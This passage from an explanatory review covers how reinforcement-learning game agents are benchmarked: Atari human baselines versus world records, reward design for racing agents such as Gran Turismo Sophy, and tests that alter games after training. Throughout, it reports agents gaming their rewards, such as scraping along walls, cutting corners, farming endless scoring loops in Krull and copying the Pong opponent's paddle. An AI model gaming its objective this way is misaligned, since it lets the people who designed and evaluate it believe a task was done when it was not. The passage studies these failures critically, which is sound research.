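- Episodes end at game over, not when the agent loses a life.
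- An episode also ends after 5 minutes without reward. There is no other limit, except for a practical one of 100 hours.
- Researchers report the average score over 100 consecutive training episodes, after 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames.

The last rule stops researchers from choosing the best network they happened to see during training. It also shows whether an agent's performance was stable.

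To see how much such rules matter, the team retrained Rainbow with sticky actions, the full set of actions and no information about lost lives, but kept a 30-minute limit. Rainbow's median score fell from 4.20 percent in the original paper to 2.61 percent, on a scale where random play is 0 percent and the human record is 100 percent. This drop of 1.59 points is almost as large as the 1.8-point difference between Rainbow and DQN when both trained under the same rules. A reader comparing two papers could mistake a change in the rules for several years of progress.

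Some of the drop may have come from the team's own version of Rainbow, which differed slightly from the original. The team also trained only once on most games, because running the whole benchmark once took about a year on one graphics processor.

### The person behind 100 percent

Most papers measure agents against a much lower human score. The human-normalised score is

$$\text{HNS} = \frac{a - r}{h - r}$$

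where a is the agent's score, r the score of random play, and h the score of a human reference player.

For most games, the human baseline comes from a professional games tester in DeepMind's 2015 study of DQN. Mnih and colleagues gave the tester about two hours to practise each game, then averaged the scores from around 20 episodes of at most 5 minutes each. The tester used the same emulator as the agent, without sound, and could not pause or save the game.

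This was a reasonable way to compare DQN with a person, since DQN also played for at most 5 minutes. But later researchers kept the tester's scores as the baseline when they extended their agents' episodes to 30 minutes. In a game where points build up steadily, an agent could score several times as much as the tester by playing for longer.

Toromanoff and colleagues call the tester's scores a beginner's baseline. They replaced them with world records from Twin Galaxies, a video game record-keeping organisation that had entries for 58 of the 61 games. On the usual human-normalised scale, these records have a median of about 4,400 percent, compared with around 200 percent for the original Rainbow.

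The records also have a mean of 99,300 percent, but this is a poor summary because one game, Video Pinball, accounts for roughly 85 percent of it. The tester scored 17,668 points in that game, close to the 15,721 from random play, so the record of 89,218,328 works out to about 4.6 million percent. An agent that improves slightly in such a game can greatly raise its average human-normalised score.

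Space Invaders shows how much the reference matters. Rainbow's published score there is 18,789:

| Reference player | Reference score | Rainbow's normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Games tester | 1,669 | 1,217% |
| World record holder | 621,535 | 3.0% |

It can be technically accurate to call the same agent 12 times as good as a human or hopelessly behind, depending on which humans it is compared with. But "superhuman" suggests that an agent plays better than the best people, not just someone with two hours of practice.

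The next table shows how Rainbow and an improved version called Rainbow-IQN compare with the records at different time limits:

| Time limit | Rainbow, median | Rainbow, games above record | Rainbow-IQN, median | Rainbow-IQN, games above record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 0 | 2.61% | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 1 | 2.81% | 1 |
| None | 2.83% | 3 | 3.13% | 4 |

The scores in all rows come from the same training runs, so the time limit accounts for the differences between them. Even with no time limit, Rainbow got less than 3 percent of the way from random play to the record in half of the games. Longer episodes mainly help agents that have already learned to survive. In Asteroids, Rainbow-IQN played indefinitely in all five training runs, while Rainbow failed to do so in all five.

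Exploits explain only part of the gap. Toromanoff and colleagues blame scoring loops and reward clipping in some games, but in others the agent lacks knowledge that people already have. In River Raid, for example, shooting a fuel container gives points immediately, while collecting it lets the player fly longer. People know what fuel is for, but the agents didn't learn to collect it and soon died.

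### Superhuman claims after 2019

In 2020, DeepMind announced that its agent Agent57 had beaten the human baseline in all 57 games of a widely used Atari set. This was a real advance, since earlier agents had done very well on average while scoring almost nothing in games such as Montezuma's Revenge. To emphasise these weak spots, Agent57's designers used a capped score:

$$\text{CHNS} = \max\{\min\{\text{HNS},\,1\},\,0\}$$

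Anything above the human baseline counts as 100 percent, and anything below random play counts as zero. Here is how two invented agents would compare:

| Agent | Game 1 | Game 2 | Mean HNS | Mean capped score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1,000% | 0% | 500% | 50% |
| All-rounder | 110% | 110% | 110% | 100% |

Fan objects that the capped score hides how well an agent plays once it has passed the baseline. DeepMind's MuZero had a higher uncapped mean and median than Agent57. Fan also repeats the complaint that the baseline underestimates how well people play. Ecoffet and colleagues criticised Agent57, a rival system, for its mostly deterministic tests.

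Fan also objects to how much practice Agent57 had. It trained on about 100 billion frames, which he converts into 52.7 years of continuous play. He points out that no human record can have taken that long, because Atari games had not existed for that many years. He recommends limiting training to 200 million frames, or about 38 days of play. This is a fair criticism of how efficiently Agent57 learns, but not of how well it plays once trained.

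Go-Explore's above-human results look very different next to the records. This table uses the version that had no special information about the games, tested with sticky actions and a limit of 400,000 frames. The percentages use the baselines from the 2019 audit:

| Game | Go-Explore's score | Relative to the tester | Relative to the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 1,422,628 | 14,274% | 109% |
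| Private Eye | 95,756 | 138% | 94% |
| Solaris | 19,671 | 174% | 16% |
| Pitfall | 6,954 | 107% | 6% |
| Gravitar | 7,588 | 236% | 5% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 43,791 | 921% | 4% |

Of the 11 difficult games that Ecoffet and colleagues tested this way, only Centipede has a score above the human record. The version of their algorithm that used information about the game did beat the human record in Montezuma's Revenge.

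Fan and colleagues claim that GDI broke 22 human world records after only 200 million frames of training, but the definition in Fan's review also counts ties. Against the records from the 2019 audit, the better version of GDI exceeds the record in 16 games and ties it in Boxing, Breakout, Chopper Command and Pong, where nobody can score more than 21. Tennis and Double Dunk, for which the audit found no record, are probably the other two.

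One of the 16 games is Krull, where GDI scored 594,540 points against a human record of 104,100. Evolved agents had already found an endless scoring loop in that game. Beating a human record therefore doesn't prove that an agent plays as the designers intended, and could even be a sign that it has found a better way to farm points.

GDI averaged 154 percent on the record scale, compared with 126 percent for Agent57, although at least 35 of the 57 records remained unbroken. With the 2019 records, six games account for about two-thirds of GDI's mean: Assault, James Bond, Krull, Star Gunner, Time Pilot and Up'n Down. Fan's review ranks GDI first on several measures, but it is hardly independent because he helped develop the agent.

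### The case for keeping a modest baseline

An easy baseline can still measure progress if it stays the same. For any one game, the two scales differ only by a constant factor:

$$\frac{a-r}{h-r} = \frac{w-r}{h-r}\cdot\frac{a-r}{w-r}$$

Here w is the world record. In Space Invaders, the factor is about 405 for every agent, so an agent that scores twice as high as another on the tester's scale also does so on the record scale. Replacing the tester would change which agents are labelled "superhuman" but not their order in that game. Keeping the old baseline also lets researchers compare new agents with DQN without recalculating ten years of results.

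The modest baseline was also a useful target because it drew attention to the few games in which agents still couldn't match a person with two hours of practice. Researchers developed better exploration methods for those games. A world record would have been a poor target for games where agents hadn't scored any points yet.

The defence is weaker for results combined across games, because each game has a different factor. In Fan's example, MuZero has a higher median than GDI on the tester's scale but a lower one on the record scale, so the choice of human baseline can determine which agent ranks higher. Readers can check this if the raw scores for every game are reported.

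### How reliable the human records are

The world records are a more demanding reference than the tester's scores, but they are an imperfect measure of the best human play, and some aren't scores. For example, Twin Galaxies recorded distance for Enduro, so Toromanoff and colleagues had to estimate the points. They also marked their figures for Boxing, Pong and Skiing as estimates.

Two human records may be impossible for agents to reach, even with perfect play. The record in Freeway is 38, but Ecoffet and colleagues give the maximum score as 34. The record in Pitfall is 114,000, and they give the maximum as 112,000. The record holders probably used different game settings or a different version of the game from the one in the benchmark.

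Score counters affect people's records too. The records in Beam Rider, Chopper Command and Seaquest are all 999,999, which seems to be the highest number the counter can show. The record holders might have been able to play on for hours. The Video Pinball record is 89 million, so the counter must have rolled over many times. If an agent's software doesn't correct for rollover, its reported score can't exceed about 1 percent of that record.

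The records also differ in how hard people tried to set them. Rainbow is far from the human record in most games, but its published score of 14,199 in Assault is well above the record of 8,647, possibly because few people competed seriously at that game. Each record is also a person's best game, while researchers usually report an agent's average over many games, so the comparison favors the human.

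In 2018 Twin Galaxies removed all the scores of Todd Rogers, a well-known player, after a dispute over his time in the Atari game Dragster, which other players had argued was impossible. The 2019 audit used the list as it stood on July 25 of that year, so it didn't include his scores, but the case shows that a listed score may not be valid.

Human records can correct a misleading comparison even when they are imperfect. Lehman and colleagues put the previous Q\*bert record at around 24,000, but the 2019 audit lists 2,400,000. Within its time limit, the agent that exploited the blinking platforms therefore scored less than half as much as the best human.

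It is unclear how many human records still stand in 2026. No one appears to have published a count under SABER's rules for agents from 2025 or 2026. Results from individual games suggest the number has fallen since 2021, but not to zero. The 2022 agent MEME slightly exceeded the record of 82,058 in Bank Heist, but its average score in Road Runner was 22 percent of the record.

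## Reports from racing games: corner-cutting and wall-riding

A race has a clearer aim than most Atari games, because the fastest car wins. An agent rewarded only for its finishing time would have no reason to circle in a lagoon, as OpenAI's boat did in CoastRunners. But an agent that can't yet finish the race can learn very little from this reward. Suppose it loses 1 point per step until it crosses the line, and each attempt stops after 1,000 steps. Every unfinished attempt scores −1,000, whether the car got round nine corners or none.

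Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, describe Gran Turismo Sophy, Sony's agent for the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport. The paper's first draft, quoted in its *Peer Review File*, reported that an agent given a constant penalty per step never learned to complete the track. Even an agent that can finish gets only one lap time for hundreds of decisions. Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it is hard to tell which of those decisions made the lap faster or slower.

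Researchers therefore use a substitute reward that the agent receives at every step, based on a measure such as its speed or the distance it has covered. The choice affects how the agent drives. *Reward Signal Design for Autonomous Racing* (2021) compares several such rewards on a track with random obstacles. An agent rewarded for steering as little as possible took a long way around the obstacles and averaged 10.2 seconds a lap. The fastest agent averaged 8.8 seconds but completed only 94.3 percent of its laps, while an agent with no racing reward took 11.1 seconds and completed 99.8 percent.

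### Sliding along the guard rail in WRC 6

In *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues trained agents on the rally game World Rally Championship 6. Each agent received its speed and a small image of the road. At each step, it chose one of 32 combinations of steering, accelerator, brake and handbrake.

The team first considered a reward that Mnih and colleagues had used in another racing game. It depends on the car's speed v and the angle α between the car's heading and the direction of the road:

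$$R = v\cos\alpha$$

A car driving straight along the road at 100 km/h earns a reward of 100. At the same speed, it earns 87 if it points 30 degrees away from the road and nothing if it drives straight across. This reward didn't stop the car from sliding along the guard rail. Jaritz and colleagues explain that the rail runs in the same direction as the road, so a car pressed against it at 100 km/h still earns 100.

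*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) lists this reward as r = v, where v is the part of the car's velocity that points along the lane, not its total speed. Jaritz and colleagues didn't test a reward for raw speed, which would presumably also have allowed sliding because it ignores direction.

Their remedy was to subtract the car's distance d from the middle of the road:

$$R = v(\cos\alpha - d)$$

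They also tried two versions that take the width of the road into account. One penalises distance only once the car has left the road, and the other increases the penalty smoothly around the edge. To compare the rewards, they retrained the same network on a single track and changed nothing else:

| Reward | Hits per kilometre | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and angle | 9.2 | 106.3 km/h |
| Speed, angle and distance from the middle | 2.3 | 91.4 km/h |

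This is good evidence that the distance penalty reduced collisions. But the team counted collisions of every kind, so the table doesn't show how many were slides along the rail.

The agent that hit more things was also faster. At these speeds it would cover a kilometre in about 34 seconds, compared with 39 for the more careful agent. The original reward would have been the better choice if the researchers had wanted only speed, but they also wanted the car to drive well, and they describe the faster agent's style as much rougher.

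The distance penalty also discourages a good racing line, which doesn't stay in the middle of the road. Jaritz and colleagues noticed that their agents failed to take bends on the inside, and they blame this on a lack of anticipation and on the car always trying to stay in the centre. This isn't an exploit, because the reward encourages the agents to stay in the centre.

None of these rewards penalised collisions directly, yet collisions became rarer during training. The researchers attribute this to the car losing speed when it hits something, which reduces its reward. The game's physics therefore discouraged some collisions, but not enough to keep the car off the rail.

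### Grinding along walls in Gran Turismo Sport

Fuchs and colleagues rewarded progress instead of speed. At every step, their program finds the point on the track's centre line closest to the car. The reward is the distance this point has moved since the last step. Driving back and forth earns nothing in total, which prevents the simplest kind of point farming.

It also leaves the agent free to choose its own line. *Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that a car makes more progress along the centre line by driving on the inside of a bend. If the centre line has a radius of 50 metres and the car drives at a radius of 45, each metre of driving counts as 1.11 metres of progress. Racing drivers look for short paths too, so this is mostly desirable. But at a radius of 35 metres, each metre counts as 1.43, even if the car is on the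 grass.

When Fuchs and colleagues rewarded their agents only for progress, the agents did not brake for sharp bends but instead scraped along the wall until the road straightened.

They attribute this to discounting. For the faster of their two cars, the discount factor was 0.982 per step, with ten steps a second in training. A metre of progress one second away is then worth 0.83 metres now, and a metre six seconds away is worth 0.34. Suppose that braking for a bend costs 20 metres of progress after one second but brings a gain of 40 metres after six, thanks to a faster exit. Braking leaves the car 20 metres further ahead, but the agent values it at

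$$-20 \times 0.83 + 40 \times 0.34 \approx -3$$

and does not brake. On this explanation, the fault lies in a setting the researchers chose.

The 2021 paper uses the same penalty for touching walls but gives a different reason for it, which is to keep the agent from learning to save time by hitting them. If hitting walls does save time, an agent that looked much further ahead would still do it, and the fault would lie in how the game models collisions. Neither paper gives lap times for an agent trained without the penalty, so we can't tell which explanation is right, or whether each is right for different bends.

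### Why a fixed penalty failed

Fuchs and colleagues tried the obvious fix for wall-riding, subtracting a fixed number of points for every step the car spent against a wall. Depending on the size of the penalty, the agent either did not react or braked fully and stood still to avoid touching anything.

Both failures can happen at the same bend, as in this invented example. The agent earns 1 point per metre of progress and makes ten decisions a second. Cars average 50 metres a second on the rest of the track, so saving a second is worth 50 points.

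- A skilled agent can brake for the bend or scrape along the wall. Scraping saves 0.6 seconds, worth 30 points, and means 10 steps of contact at 40 metres a second.
- A beginner can stand still or attempt the bend. The attempt earns 100 points of progress, but the beginner spends 40 steps against the wall at 10 metres a second.

The table shows what the beginner gains by attempting the bend instead of standing still, and what the skilled agent gains by scraping instead of braking:

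| Penalty per step of contact | Beginner attempts the bend | Skilled agent scrapes the wall |
|---|---|---|
| None | +100 | +30 |
| 2 points | +20 | +10 |
| 4 points | −60 | −10 |
| 0.005 × speed² | +80 | −50 |

A 2-point penalty is too small to stop the skilled agent from scraping. A 4-point penalty removes the benefit of scraping, but it also makes parking the beginner's best option, so the beginner never gets the practice it needs to become skilled. No fixed penalty works here, because the skilled agent keeps scraping when the penalty is below 3 points and the beginner parks when it is above 2.5.

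The last row follows the solution that Fuchs and colleagues adopted. They made the penalty proportional to the square of the car's speed, and therefore to its kinetic energy:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{prog}} - c_w \lVert \mathbf{v}_t \rVert^2 \quad \text{while the car touches a wall}$$

Here c_w sets the strength of the penalty. A skilled agent loses much more reward for a fast scrape than a beginner does for a slow bump. The penalty also falls to zero as the car slows to a stop, which gives a clumsy agent less incentive to avoid moving.

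Another way to deal with parked cars is to penalise standing still. *Vision based driving agent for race car simulation environments* (Bári, 2025) describes an agent that also earns its reward from progress. The program ends the episode with a penalty if the car makes too little progress within a set time, leaves the track, turns back or suffers damage.

### Lap times against human players

With the new penalty, Fuchs and colleagues' agents beat the best recorded human time in all three tests. The human times came from earlier online competitions with the same cars and tracks:

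| Test | Agent | Fastest human | Median human | Human players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audi TT Cup, first track | 75.913 s | 76.062 s | 82.300 s | 52,303 |
| Mazda Demio, first track | 99.408 s | 99.445 s | 107.259 s | 28,083 |
| Audi TT Cup, harder track | 126.701 s | 127.319 s | 133.980 s | 52,335 |

The agents' driving suggests that they did not win by using the walls. They approached bends from the outside, cut to the inside and moved back out, much as the fastest human did. On the harder track, the agent started slowing about 100 metres before a hairpin. An expert player who studied the agent said he could technically drive the same line, but would touch the wall in 999 out of 1,000 attempts and ruin his lap.

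The agent's advantage came partly from its precision and reaction time. It reacted in about 4 milliseconds, compared with roughly 200 for a person. When the researchers delayed its reactions by 100 milliseconds without retraining it, it braked too late for the sharpest bend, hit the wall and lost 1.4 seconds, far more than its winning margin.

### The reward terms of Gran Turismo Sophy

Unlike Fuchs and colleagues' agents, which drove alone, Sophy had to race against other cars, so its reward needed many more parts. Wurman and colleagues tuned the weight of each part by hand for each of three tracks: Dragon Trail Seaside, Lago Maggiore and the Circuit de la Sarthe.

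| Term | What the agent gains or loses, before weighting |
|---|---|
| Course progress | Gains the metres covered along the centre line, but nothing while off course |
| Off-course penalty | Loses time off course × speed² (on Sarthe, time × speed, doubled in two difficult chicanes) |
| Wall penalty | Loses time in contact with a wall × speed² |
| Tyre-slip penalty | Loses more the more the tyres slip sideways (not used on Sarthe) |
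| Passing bonus | Gains the metres won from each nearby opponent, and loses the metres given up |
| Any-collision penalty | Loses 1 for contact with another car, whoever caused it |
| Rear-end penalty | Loses the squared difference in velocity when it hits a car in front |
| Unsporting-collision penalty | Loses 1 for certain avoidable collisions (Sarthe only) |

With only the progress reward, an agent behind a fast enough car learned to follow it and collect progress without risking a crash. The passing bonus makes overtaking worthwhile. Because the bonus is symmetric, an agent can't earn points by repeatedly passing a car and dropping back, which Wurman and colleagues say is why they chose this form.

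The researchers made an exception for the two difficult chicanes on Sarthe, where they switched off the passing bonus so that the agent wouldn't cut corners to overtake. If this also switched off the penalty for falling behind, an agent could in principle drop back in the chicanes and then earn points by overtaking again on the next straight. It would still lose progress, and the researchers don't report that any agent tried this.

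### When cutting a corner pays

Sophy's reward discourages corner-cutting in two ways, and another invented example shows why one might not be enough. As before, a second saved is worth 50 points. The agent can drive straight across the grass, which saves 1.5 seconds, or just clip the inside of the bend, which saves 0.3 seconds. While the car is off course, it earns no progress reward:

| Route | Value of the time saved | Progress reward lost while off course | Net gain |
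|---|---|---|---|
| Across the grass | 75 | 120 | −45 |
| Clipping the bend | 15 | 6 | +9 |

Withholding the progress reward stops the long cut but not the short one, which the off-course penalty has to deter. If clipping the bend puts the car off course for 0.1 seconds at 180 km/h, the penalty is 0.1 × 180² = 3,240 before weighting. With any weight above about 0.003, the penalty exceeds the reward gained from the short cut.

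Wurman and colleagues trained agents on Lago Maggiore with and without the off-course penalty, five times each. Without the penalty, the share of laps within the track limits fell from 98 to 90 percent, but the lap time surprisingly rose from 114.47 to 115.07 seconds. In Sony AI's *Training the World’s Fastest Gran Turismo Racer*, by contrast, a car that ignores the track limits goes faster, although the game would give it a 28-second penalty. Cutting corners may help only on some tracks. The agents in the test may also have had less reason to learn good shortcuts if they still earned no progress reward while off course.

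Gran Turismo's own penalty takes effect later than a penalty in the agent's reward. In the game, a penalised car has to slow to 100 km/h when it reaches certain zones of the track. This affects who wins the race, but it comes too late to teach the agent much. Suppose a car that averages 180 km/h has to drive at 100 km/h for 28 seconds, starting half a minute after it cut a corner. It loses about 620 metres. With Sophy's discount factor of 0.9896 per step, the agent values that loss at less than 9 metres when it decides whether to cut. A penalty in the reward arrives at the moment of the offence, so discounting hardly reduces it.

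However, even with a penalty in the reward, an agent will leave the track whenever the benefit outweighs the penalty, and the researchers have to set the penalty without knowing every corner an agent might cut. In Sophy's races against people, both sides received several small penalties for exceeding the track limits, mostly in the final chicane on Sarthe. Wurman and colleagues don't say whether Sophy had misjudged the chicane or had learned that leaving the track there was worth the penalty.

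Later Gran Turismo agents have similar penalties in their rewards. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) describes a penalty that keeps the agent from using walls to change direction quickly. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025), which covers the newer Gran Turismo 7, describes a penalty for the same purpose and another for cutting corners. These penalties show that designers still expect such exploits, but they aren't evidence that an agent attempted them.

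### Stewards and timid agents

A penalty for unfair driving is much harder to write than one for leaving the track. In racing, human stewards review incidents and decide who deserves a penalty. Their rules are ambiguous, and their decisions depend on context, such as how the contact affected the other car's race. Sophy received data from the game showing only that two cars had touched, not who was to blame.

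Wurman and colleagues first tried to have the program assign blame for collisions. But as their rules for this became more detailed, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting agents much too aggressive. The researchers don't explain why, but the agents may have learned to seek out collisions that the rules excused.

They therefore penalised every collision, regardless of fault, and added extra penalties for collisions that stewards would probably find unacceptable. When they removed parts of these penalties in later tests, the agent became notably more aggressive. The test drivers and stewards called those versions much too unsportsmanlike.

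Raising the general collision penalty also failed, because it made the agent very timid on Sarthe. According to the *Peer Review File*, an agent with too strong a penalty becomes afraid to pass and gives up its line to get out of an opponent's way. Suppose overtaking earns 30 points and a beginner causes a collision in one attempt out of ten. With a 500-point penalty, the beginner loses an average of 50 points per attempt to penalties, more than it can earn by overtaking, so it stops trying. An expert who collides once in 50 attempts would lose only 10 points on average and should go ahead. As with the parked car, the penalty can prevent the agent from getting the practice it needs to collide less often.

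The extra penalty on Sarthe was meant to prevent this. It applied when the agent ran into the back or side of another car on a straight, and to collisions in a bend unless an opponent hit the agent from behind. The agents' driving also depended on the opponents they trained against. Those that faced only the game's own, slower drivers became too aggressive, while those that faced an aggressive opponent became less competitive.

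The stewards' judgements affected Sophy's reward only indirectly, when the researchers rewrote its terms after hearing them. They also influenced the choice of the final agent. Training produced thousands of slightly different versions, which the team narrowed down with automatic tests, a human committee and races against test drivers. One reviewer objected that human expertise seemed to have gone into every part of the system. The researchers replied that this was a lesson of the project, since people will have to be involved in building systems that respect social norms.

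### The races against professionals

Sophy's first event against top players took place on July 2, 2021. In solo time trials, it beat three of the world's best players:

| Track | Driver | Driver's best | Sophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon Trail Seaside | Emily Jones | 107.964 s | 106.417 s |
| Lago Maggiore | Valerio Gallo | 114.466 s | 114.249 s |
| Sarthe | Igor Fraga | 194.888 s | 193.080 s |

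Sophy was faster than anyone on an empty track, but in the team races on the same day, four top Japanese players beat four copies of it by 86 points to 70. Sophy lost partly because it was too timid around other cars. The researchers found afterwards that on Sarthe it had even slowed down and moved over to let an opponent pass.

The team then changed the training situations, enlarged the network, improved the mix of opponents and adjusted the reward slightly. Sophy won the rematch on October 21 by 104 points to 52, taking first and second place in all three races. Because so much changed at once, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the reward. The researchers concede that a single race isn't statistically significant, although the October version consistently beat the July version in their tests.

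On Sarthe, Sophy received two penalties for excessive contact, while the human drivers received one penalty and two warnings. The crowded start on that track was so difficult that the team used a separate version of the agent for the first 2,100 metres. The leading Sophy car still collided with a human driver in the first chicane and fell to last place, but it recovered and won.

### Shortcuts and wall hits in Trackmania

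Trackmania, a series of racing games with a large online community, has simpler rules. In the 2020 version, players drive from start to finish through a fixed number of checkpoints as quickly as possible (Hall of Dreams, *Trackmania I*). Most reports on agents come from hobbyists and the gaming press, and these reports seldom give the reward or the number of training runs.

The best-known agents are those of a YouTuber called Yosh. According to The Drive's *This AI-Driven Trackmania Bot Can't Be Beat*, one of them tended to smash into walls for a short-term reward, then learned that this didn't help in the long run. This resembles the short-sightedness that Fuchs and colleagues blamed for wall-grinding, except that more training seems to have fixed it. The Autopian's *How a YouTuber Spent Years Teaching AI How to Beat Him* says an agent snaked back and forth along straights because it was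 pursuing reward. That may be right, but without knowing the reward we can't tell whether snaking earned extra points, made the car faster or was a habit left over from training.

Experienced Trackmania players use certain slides to gain speed. One hobby project, *Engineered rewards (speedslide, neoslide)*, gave its agent small bonuses for two kinds of slide. The bonuses didn't improve its best time on the track A01, and the project's notes recommend leaving them out. An agent could also slide where it doesn't help, just to collect the bonus.

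Agents have become very fast without these bonuses. The open-source project Linesight claims to have beaten ten of twelve prestigious world records in the game's official campaign. Dexerto's *YouTuber uses AI to shatter Trackmania’s untouchable record* reports that an agent trained by Yosh beat the two-year-old human record of 23.79 seconds on A01.

### When an exploit is legitimate technique

Human players look for the same kinds of tricks. MeinMMO's *Player achieves impossible shortcut in Trackmania after 13 years* describes how a player called Rolling launched his car into the air, spun and landed back on the track just before the finish. Players had been looking for shortcuts for 13 years. The track's designers may never have intended such a jump, but the community admired it as a feat of skill.

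If an agent found that jump, it would be odd to call the result a failure of its reward, because Trackmania rewards the fastest route through the checkpoints and both the agent and the player would have found such a route. Linesight's developers tell users not to submit its runs to the official leaderboards because the runs are tool-assisted. A person who drove the same route by hand could submit it.

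Gran Turismo uses a different limit, counting a car as off course when at least three of its tyres are out of bounds, so a driver may put two wheels over the edge. Some kerbs and strips of tarmac outside the track also count as in bounds. Sony AI describes Sophy using as much of the kerb as possible, which is good driving under these rules unless a third tyre goes out of bounds.

Wall-riding is harder to classify. Jaritz and colleagues observed that even the best human players of their rally game collide with the scenery. If the rules allow it and it saves time, a player who wants only the fastest time should do it, and so should an agent competing with that player. But it would be misleading to present the result as evidence of skill at driving real cars, because scraping along a real barrier at 150 km/h could wreck the car and injure the driver. Researchers who want to make that claim need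 to penalise wall contact even if the game doesn't.

Another useful question is whether people can learn from the agent. Jones and Fraga both said Sophy had shown them lines they hadn't considered. Gallo lost to Sophy on Lago Maggiore by about two tenths of a second, but later improved his time there to 114.181 seconds, slightly faster than Sophy's winning lap.

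## Tests that alter the game after training

A car scraping along a wall is easy to spot on video. Other agents look like competent players but rely on something a person would not, and this is not visible in the video or the score. To find these agents, researchers change one thing about the game after training and measure the score again without training the agent further. The most useful changes are ones a competent player would hardly notice or would welcome, such as a new colour for the cars or an opponent that often stands still.

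Suppose one Pong agent moves its paddle to the height of the ball, and another copies the height of its opponent's paddle. If the opponent always follows the ball, both agents end up in the right place and score about the same. To tell the agents apart, a test must put the ball and the opponent's paddle at different heights.

### From built-in modes to edited memory

In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) tested the Atari agent DQN on the alternative game modes built into many Atari cartridges. They found evidence that DQN became too specialised in the version it had trained on. Two standard techniques helped it learn more general features: dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and ℓ2 regularisation, which penalises large weights. Starting from those features, DQN could learn a similar version of the game with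 considerably less play.

For *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Witty and colleagues wrote their own adjustable version of the maze game Amidar. They present it as a proof of concept for simulators that can create situations an agent would never reach in ordinary play.

If an altered game is harder, an agent may score lower only because of the added difficulty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) criticizes earlier tests for this reason and mostly uses changes meant to make games easier. It uses a tool that *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) introduced with 50 variations of 16 games. By 2025 the tool had more than 224 variations.

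The games' source code isn't public, so HackAtari rewrites the console's memory while the game runs. In Freeway, setting memory cells 77 to 86 to zero turns all the cars black. Pong is more complicated because the game stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two places, and changing one of them has no effect. The "lazy enemy" version of Pong works like this:

1. The program compares the ball's current position with its previous one to see which way it is going.
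2. While the ball travels towards the agent, the program keeps resetting the opponent's paddle to the height at which it hit the ball.
3. Once the agent has returned the ball, the opponent can move again.

This should make the game no harder, since the opponent has less time to get into position.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found the Pong shortcut by using agents whose decisions people can read. They gave the agents a list of objects and relations, such as the distance between two objects, instead of a picture. They trained a small neural network on this list, then converted the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action.

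In Pong, the tree's decisions depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers then found that the opponent follows the ball with a slight delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the height of the ball and the height of the opponent's paddle was 99.6 percent. It may be lower when a trained agent plays, because a trained agent wins points with shots the opponent can't reach.

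To check that ordinary deep agents relied on the paddle too, the team made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. Both kinds of agent fell to about the level of random play. In the separate HackAtari tests, a PPO agent's average score fell from 16.0 to −12.6 against the lazy opponent. (Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21.)

In an invented example, the opponent hits the ball at height 60, and the ball travels diagonally to the agent's side, arriving at height 120. In the normal game, the opponent's paddle also moves to about 120, so an agent that copies it is ready for the ball. The lazy opponent stays at 60, so the agent waits 60 pixels away from the ball and misses it, because its paddle is only 16 pixels high.

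Delfosse and colleagues fixed the problem by removing the opponent from the list of objects. The new agent could also play against the invisible opponent, but this was guaranteed, because hiding an object the agent never sees doesn't change its input. Its score in ordinary Pong is more informative. It averaged 17.5, compared with 17.2 for the agent that could see the opponent, so the shortcut was unnecessary for a high score.

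The paper calls the problem previously unknown, but *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already hinted at it. That study compared two opponents in a home-made version of Pong, one that always followed the ball and one that followed it only when it was approaching. The 2021 paper suggests that agents trained against the first opponent used its paddle as an extra clue to the ball's position.

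Researchers have also studied what Pong agents look at by highlighting the parts of the picture that most affect their decisions. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), an agent preparing its winning shot attended to little except its own paddle, which the paper attributes to the game's determinism. In the 2024 study, similar maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected of a sensible player, but the same kind of agent failed when the opponent disappeared. These maps can show that an object affects a decision, but not how the agent uses it.

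Copying the opponent's paddle wins ordinary Pong within the rules, and a person could do it too. It is an exploit only in the weak sense that it relies on how the programmers designed the opponent. It becomes a problem when someone takes the score as evidence that the agent has learned to track the ball.

### Simplified versions of 17 games

Blüml and colleagues tested six learning methods on 32 variations of 17 games. Most of the agents came from public collections and had trained for 200 million frames. Training and testing both used sticky actions, so memorised button presses probably don't explain the results. Each agent played 30 episodes of each version.

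The team also recruited people online to play 15 of the games and one altered version of each. Each person practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and the altered version for another 15. After the team excluded incomplete or inactive sessions, 128 people remained.

These are some of the scores before and after the change. IMPALA is a method that collects experience from many copies of the game at once.

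| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, player turned red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball turned red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Freeway, cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
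| Pong, lazy opponent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 5,916 → 268 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
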